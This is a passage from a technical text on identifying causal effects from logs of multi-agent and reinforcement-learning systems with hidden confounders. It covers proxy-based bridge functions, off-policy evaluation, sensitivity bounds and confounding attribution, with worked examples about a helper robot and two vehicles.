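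The network identified the variable correctly in every episode, which is better than the hints alone allow. The first two tasks last 12 steps. A majority vote over 12 independent hints would be right in about 85% of episodes if each hint were right 65% of the time, and in about 63% if each were right 55%. The network probably learned more from the rewards, because a rewarded option shows the variable's value.

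More importantly for this section, the network was trained by comparing each estimate with the hidden variable's true value, so somebody must have recorded that value. CAE-PPO therefore suits a factor that a simulator can supply during training but that is missing later, and it can't recover one that was never recorded. The experiment is also closer to partial observability than to hidden confounding, because the agent chose its actions using only inputs that were also available to the learner.

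Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, rely on the simulator in a similar way. They found that a model can predict realistic images of the future but fail to distinguish actions with different results, such as two pushes that look the same because the object is behind a screen. Judging an agent's internal model by how well it predicts what the agent will see can therefore miss this failure. They used outcome labels from the simulator's hidden state to train their model to distinguish such futures. Its success rate was 74.6% in the task with the hidden object and 78.9% in a maze with identical-looking corridors, compared with 65.1% and 67.3% for the best of five other models. They don't claim that the model recovers the true causal structure.

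The history of a run can still be useful when the hidden factor cannot be recorded, as in the ticket-pricing method described earlier. But that method assumes that the noise is simply added to the action. Without this assumption, Shao and colleagues say, one can only put bounds on the effect.

### When hidden intent acts only through the agents' actions

In work from July 2026, Ghosh deals with a hidden factor without estimating it. The agents follow a shared intent that nobody records, and Ghosh aims to use their demonstrations to learn a model of how the environment responds to their actions. An explainer needs this kind of model to simulate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

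The method builds on the sequential backdoor condition, which determines when a log is enough to find the effect of a series of actions. For each action in the series, there must be a set of recorded variables such that:

- neither that action nor any later one affects the variables in the set, and
- the set, together with the earlier actions and their sets, d-separates the action from the outcome once the arrows leaving the action and the arrows entering later actions have been deleted.

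Ghosh's printed definition omits the first deletion. Without it, no action with a direct effect on the outcome could ever pass.

In a team, the agents' shared intent also connects one agent's action to the outcome through what its teammates do at the same moment. Ghosh therefore adds the teammates' actions to the calculation. With H for the recorded history, aⁱ for the agent's action and a⁻ⁱ for the others' actions, the result is

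P(next state | do(aⁱ), H) = Σ P(next state | aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ, H) × P(a⁻ⁱ | H), summed over a⁻ⁱ.

In the two-vehicle example, the vehicles collide whenever vehicle 1 brakes and vehicle 2 doesn't. In the log, that happens in 18% of the approaches where vehicle 1 brakes, because vehicle 2 usually brakes too. If an experimenter forced vehicle 1 to brake, vehicle 2 would brake only half the time, so they would collide in 50% of approaches. The formula gives the correct answer, 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5, using only the brake log.

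The formula works because the hazard affects collisions only through the braking. It is inaccurate for damage to vehicle 1 from hitting the hazard, because the hazard affects that outcome directly. This damage happens whenever there is a hazard and vehicle 1 drives on. Forcing vehicle 1 to drive on would cause damage in 50% of approaches. The log shows damage in 10% of the approaches where it drives on, and the formula gives about 26%, which is closer but still only about half the true figure. Ghosh's proof excludes such cases by assuming that intent influences the next state only through recorded actions and history. The helper's log also breaks this assumption, since difficulty affects success directly.

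The formula also requires every relevant combination of actions to appear in the log. If the two sensors always agreed, vehicle 1 would never brake while vehicle 2 drove on, and nobody could estimate the result of that combination. This is why Ghosh mixes random actions into the demonstrations. The strength σ is the probability that an agent acts at random, from 0 (always expert) to 1 (always random).

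Ghosh tested the method in three simulated coordination tasks: opening two doors in order, navigating without collisions, and passing each other in a narrow corridor. As σ rose, the recovered causal graphs became more accurate in all three. Errors in predicting the next state under hostile policies also fell, by up to a factor of 100 in the navigation task.

Models with better graphs predicted more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.62, but this was another case of confounding, because higher σ improved both graph quality and accuracy. When Ghosh held σ fixed, the correlation disappeared, and a model without a graph did as well on the same data. The graph still helped when information was missing. In a stretched version of the two-door room with partial views, the method's error was 0.53 times that of the model without a graph, though using a corrupted graph was worse than using none.

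Random actions did not help when the layout changed. In three rearranged layouts, the typical error was 1.9 times the original error at σ = 0.01 and 5.3 times at σ = 0.99. Too much randomness can also destroy the cooperation that the model is supposed to learn, most visibly in the corridor, where agents have to wait for each other. Ghosh also points out that a user can't determine from the model alone whether it will work in a new setting.

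### Two poor measurements can be enough

Suppose nobody recorded how hard the helper's tasks were, but two cameras each rated every task as hard or easy. Each camera is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of each other and of everything else. These ratings are proxies, meaning imperfect measurements of a hidden factor.

Help raises the success rate by 12.5 points, but comparing tasks with the same camera ratings gives an estimate with the wrong sign. Help appears to lower the success rate by 10.7 points when we match tasks on one camera's rating, and by 4.2 points when we match them on both.

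A method called proximal causal inference gets the exact answer from the same data by giving the cameras different roles. Among the tasks with help, the log shows:

| First camera's rating | Second camera says hard | Task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 76.5% | 52.6% |
| Easy | 50% | 72.5% |

The next step is to find one number for each of the second camera's ratings, h(hard) and h(easy), whose averages reproduce the success rates:

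- 0.765 × h(hard) + 0.235 × h(easy) = 0.526
- 0.5 × h(hard) + 0.5 × h(easy) = 0.725

The solution is h(hard) = 0.35 and h(easy) = 1.10. These values exaggerate the difference between the ratings by just enough to cancel the second camera's mistakes. On truly hard tasks, for example, they average 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 1.10 = 0.50, the true success rate with help. The values themselves are not probabilities, since h(easy) is greater than 1.

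The second camera labels half of all tasks "hard", so the success rate if the robot always helped would be (0.35 + 1.10) / 2 = 0.725. The same steps for tasks without help give values of 0.10 and 1.10, and a rate of 0.60. The difference is the correct 12.5 percentage points. The function h is called a bridge function because it connects the proxies to the effect.

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) lists the conditions for this calculation. For the helper, they amount to:

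- Once difficulty is given, no other hidden factor links helping to success.
- Given difficulty and whether the robot helped, the first camera's rating is unrelated to success.
- The second camera's rating depends on difficulty, but not on the first camera or on whether the robot helped.
- A bridge function exists, and the ratings vary enough with difficulty to separate all its levels, a condition called completeness.
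- At every level of difficulty, the robot sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't.

The third condition is easy to break in a multi-agent log. If the robot looks at the second camera before deciding, that camera can no longer be used in its role. The first camera is allowed to influence the robot.

### Past and future observations as proxies

In a run with many steps, the proxies may already be in the log. In *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019) proved that an earlier and a current observation can serve as the two measurements of a hidden state. Off-policy evaluation uses records of one policy to estimate how well a new one would do. In their driving example, alert drivers go faster than tired ones and have fewer accidents, so an analyst without a record of tiredness may conclude that driving fast is safe.

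At each step, their method inverts a table of probabilities for the current observation given the previous observation and the action, which generalizes solving the two equations above. The log must have at least as many possible observations as there are hidden states, and every such table must be invertible. With two states and two observations, this means that the current observation must depend on the previous one for every action. If the hidden state is drawn afresh at each step, the past contains no information about it and the method fails. The method also requires an extra observation from before the run starts.

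A direct application to a team would treat the joint action as one action. Ten agents with two choices each have 1,024 joint actions, and each joint action would need its own invertible table. Many joint actions might never occur in the log.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested a version in which the matrices only need to be as large as the hidden part of the state. In their simulation, a doctor's mood and impression of the patient affected both treatment and outcome, and the doctor's notes contained clues about that mood and impression. They compared the method with importance sampling, which reweights recorded outcomes according to how likely the new policy is to take the recorded actions. As confounding grew, importance sampling became more biased and eventually estimated that the new policy was better than the doctor's, while the estimate from their method stayed stable.

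They then searched for cases where their method had no clear advantage. In one, its estimates became erratic because the matrices were almost impossible to invert. In another, importance sampling happened to be unbiased despite the confounding. They used ten million four-step runs in each environment, far more data than an investigator of a real system is likely to have.

The helper's cameras show why weak proxies need so much data. In the table above, the second camera's rate of "hard" readings differs by 26.5 percentage points between the two rows. If both cameras were right only 55% of the time, the difference would be 0.6 points. The calculation divides by this difference, so small random errors in the log would change the answer a lot.

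Later work has extended the approach. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes an estimator by Bennett and Kallus that combines two bridge functions and remains valid if either is correct. The survey reports that, in a clinical application where ordinary estimators failed, using proxies gave the correct ranking of policies in 82% to 100% of test cases. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses proxies to correct the rewards in a learned model of the environment. A model fitted to the helper's log would need this kind of correction.

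Some methods use proxies more simply. PACE, another method from da Costa Cunha and colleagues, conditions on a single proxy as if it were an approximate record of the hidden factor. In three simulated tasks, policies with the proxy earned about 65% more reward than policies without it, and the average error in estimating a policy's value fell from 0.39 to 0.20. But the correlation between estimated and true values was only 0.17. Conditioning on one camera also improved the helper's estimate, from −19 to −10.7 points, but the sign was still wrong.

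### What proxies identify, and what nobody can check

The bridge calculation finds the effect of helping but not the difficulty of any task. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser, 2025) compares it with array decomposition, which does recover the hidden groups. Array decomposition treats the outcome as a third measurement and requires all three measurements to be independent given the hidden factor and the action. The groups must also differ in their outcomes. For the helper, it would find one group of tasks that succeeds 50% of the time with help and another that succeeds 95% of the time. An analyst would have to interpret these groups as "hard" and "easy", because the method doesn't label them.

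Sources differ on how specific the results from a bridge function can be. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, it gives only an average effect, so it can't be used to derive a policy that adapts to the context. But *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* calculates a separate effect for each recorded context. The second view seems right when the context is recorded. The helper's log could then give separate effects for day and night, for example, but not for hard and easy tasks, because difficulty isn't recorded.

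Completeness is the hardest condition to justify. Guo and colleagues explain that when variables take a limited number of values, the first proxy needs at least as many categories as the hidden factor, and that analysts generally can't verify the condition from data. An analyst can check that one camera's ratings vary with the other's. But if difficulty has three levels, ratings with only two categories can't separate them, and the analyst may not be able to tell this from the log.

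*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) compensates for a proxy that carries too little information about the hidden factor by using data from several environments where that factor's distribution differs. This identifies a prediction for a new environment, but not the effect of an action.

### How wide is the range without any proxies?

An analyst with only the original log can still calculate the largest and smallest effects consistent with it. The robot helped with half of the tasks, and 59% of those succeeded, which is 29.5% of all tasks. With help, the other half could all have failed or all have succeeded, so always helping would give a success rate between 29.5% and 79.5%. By the same reasoning, never helping would give between 39% and 89%.

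The effect of help is therefore at least 0.295 − 0.89 = −0.595 and at most 0.795 − 0.39 = +0.405. This range includes the true effect, +0.125, but also zero. With two actions and a success-or-failure outcome, the range is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero, so we can't determine the sign of an effect from such a log without further assumptions.

The marginal sensitivity model adds one assumption about how strong the hidden factor can be. Let e be the overall probability of helping and e(u) the probability when the hidden factor has the value u. The model limits how much the odds of helping can change:

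1/Λ ≤ [ e(u) / (1 − e(u)) ] ÷ [ e / (1 − e) ] ≤ Λ

If Λ = 1, the factor has no influence on helping. The robot helps with 50% of all tasks, 80% of hard ones and 20% of easy ones. The odds of helping are therefore 1, 4 and 1/4, so the true value of Λ is 4.

This limit lets us use each half of the log to bound what would have happened in the other. At Λ = 4, every type of task must be at least a quarter as common among the tasks without help as among those with it. Since 59% of tasks with help succeeded and 41% failed, at least 14.75% of the tasks without help would have succeeded with it, and at least 10.25% would still have failed. Always helping would therefore give a success rate between 36.9% and 74.4%. By the same reasoning, never helping would give between 48.75% and 86.25%. The effect of always helping rather than never helping is then between −0.49 and +0.26.

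| Limit Λ | Probability of helping, for any task | Possible effect of help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.19 |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | −0.33 to −0.07 |
| 1.86 | 35% to 65% | −0.38 to 0 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | −0.39 to +0.02 |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | −0.49 to +0.26 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | −0.595 to +0.405 |

The conclusion that help is harmful holds only if Λ is below about 1.86, the ratio of the two failure rates (0.41 / 0.22). Suppose half of the tasks fail 63% of the time with or without help, and the other half always succeed. A robot that assisted with 65% of the first group and 35% of the second would produce the same log as the helper, even though its help had no effect.

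An analyst can't determine the right value of Λ from the log, and setting it too low gives a range that looks precise but is wrong. Any limit below about 2.7 excludes the true effect of +0.125. A finding can also be false even when only a fairly strong hidden factor could explain it away. The apparent influence between the two vehicles holds up to Λ = 0.82 / 0.18, or about 4.6, but the hazard changes vehicle 1's odds of braking by a factor of 9.

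The same approach applies to whole policies. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe methods that compute the best and worst values a policy could have across all reweightings of the recorded runs within a chosen limit. A hospital might then adopt a treatment policy only if its worst value is good enough. A hidden factor can influence every decision in a run, so the range between the best and worst values tends to widen as the number of steps grows.

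### Why ranking the recorded confounders can't reveal a missing one

A developer may hope to detect a hidden confounder by measuring how much confounding there is. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, use Shapley values to divide confounding among recorded variables. For any subset S of those variables, they measure the remaining bias:

bias(S) = average difference in outcomes after adjusting for S − effect after adjusting for every recorded variable

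A variable gets a large score if adding it to the subset usually changes the bias a lot. In a simulation with 17 variables, the five true confounders had the five highest scores in repeated runs. In data from an HIV trial that assigned treatments at random, all the scores were close to zero, as they should be.

The method measures bias relative to the full set of recorded variables, so that set has zero bias by definition. Suppose the helper's log also contained the robot's battery level, which affects neither helping nor success. Adjusting for it would leave the difference at −19 points, and the method would estimate zero confounding bias. The real bias is −31.5 points, the gap between the apparent −19 and the true +12.5. If the log contained one camera's ratings instead, the method would attribute −8.3 points to the camera and miss the other −23.2.

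Brockschmidt and colleagues explicitly assume no unmeasured confounding, and their method is useful for its intended purpose of showing which recorded variables matter. Those variables can also help in choosing Λ. If distance to the task triples the robot's odds of helping, it would be hard to rule out a hidden factor that changes them 1.86-fold.

### What an explanation should report

An explanation should first list the variables the explainer had and mark which of them the agent also had when it acted. It should then give the assumed causal graph and state which arrows the explainer left out and why. Readers need this information because the proxy method fails if the second camera influences the robot, and Ghosh's formula fails if intent affects the outcome directly.

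The third item is how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the conclusion. The "may" conditions in explanations of robot teams can't cover this, because they refer only to tasks already in the logs. Stating this strength is also more informative than a general warning that correlation isn't causation, because a reader who knows the system can judge whether a factor that strong is plausible.

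For the helper, the explanation could read: "Tasks succeeded 59% of the time with help and 78% without it. The log records only whether the robot helped and whether the task succeeded. The difference is an effect of helping only if nothing else influenced both. A hidden factor that raised the chance of help to 65% for some tasks and lowered it to 35% for others could account for the whole difference."
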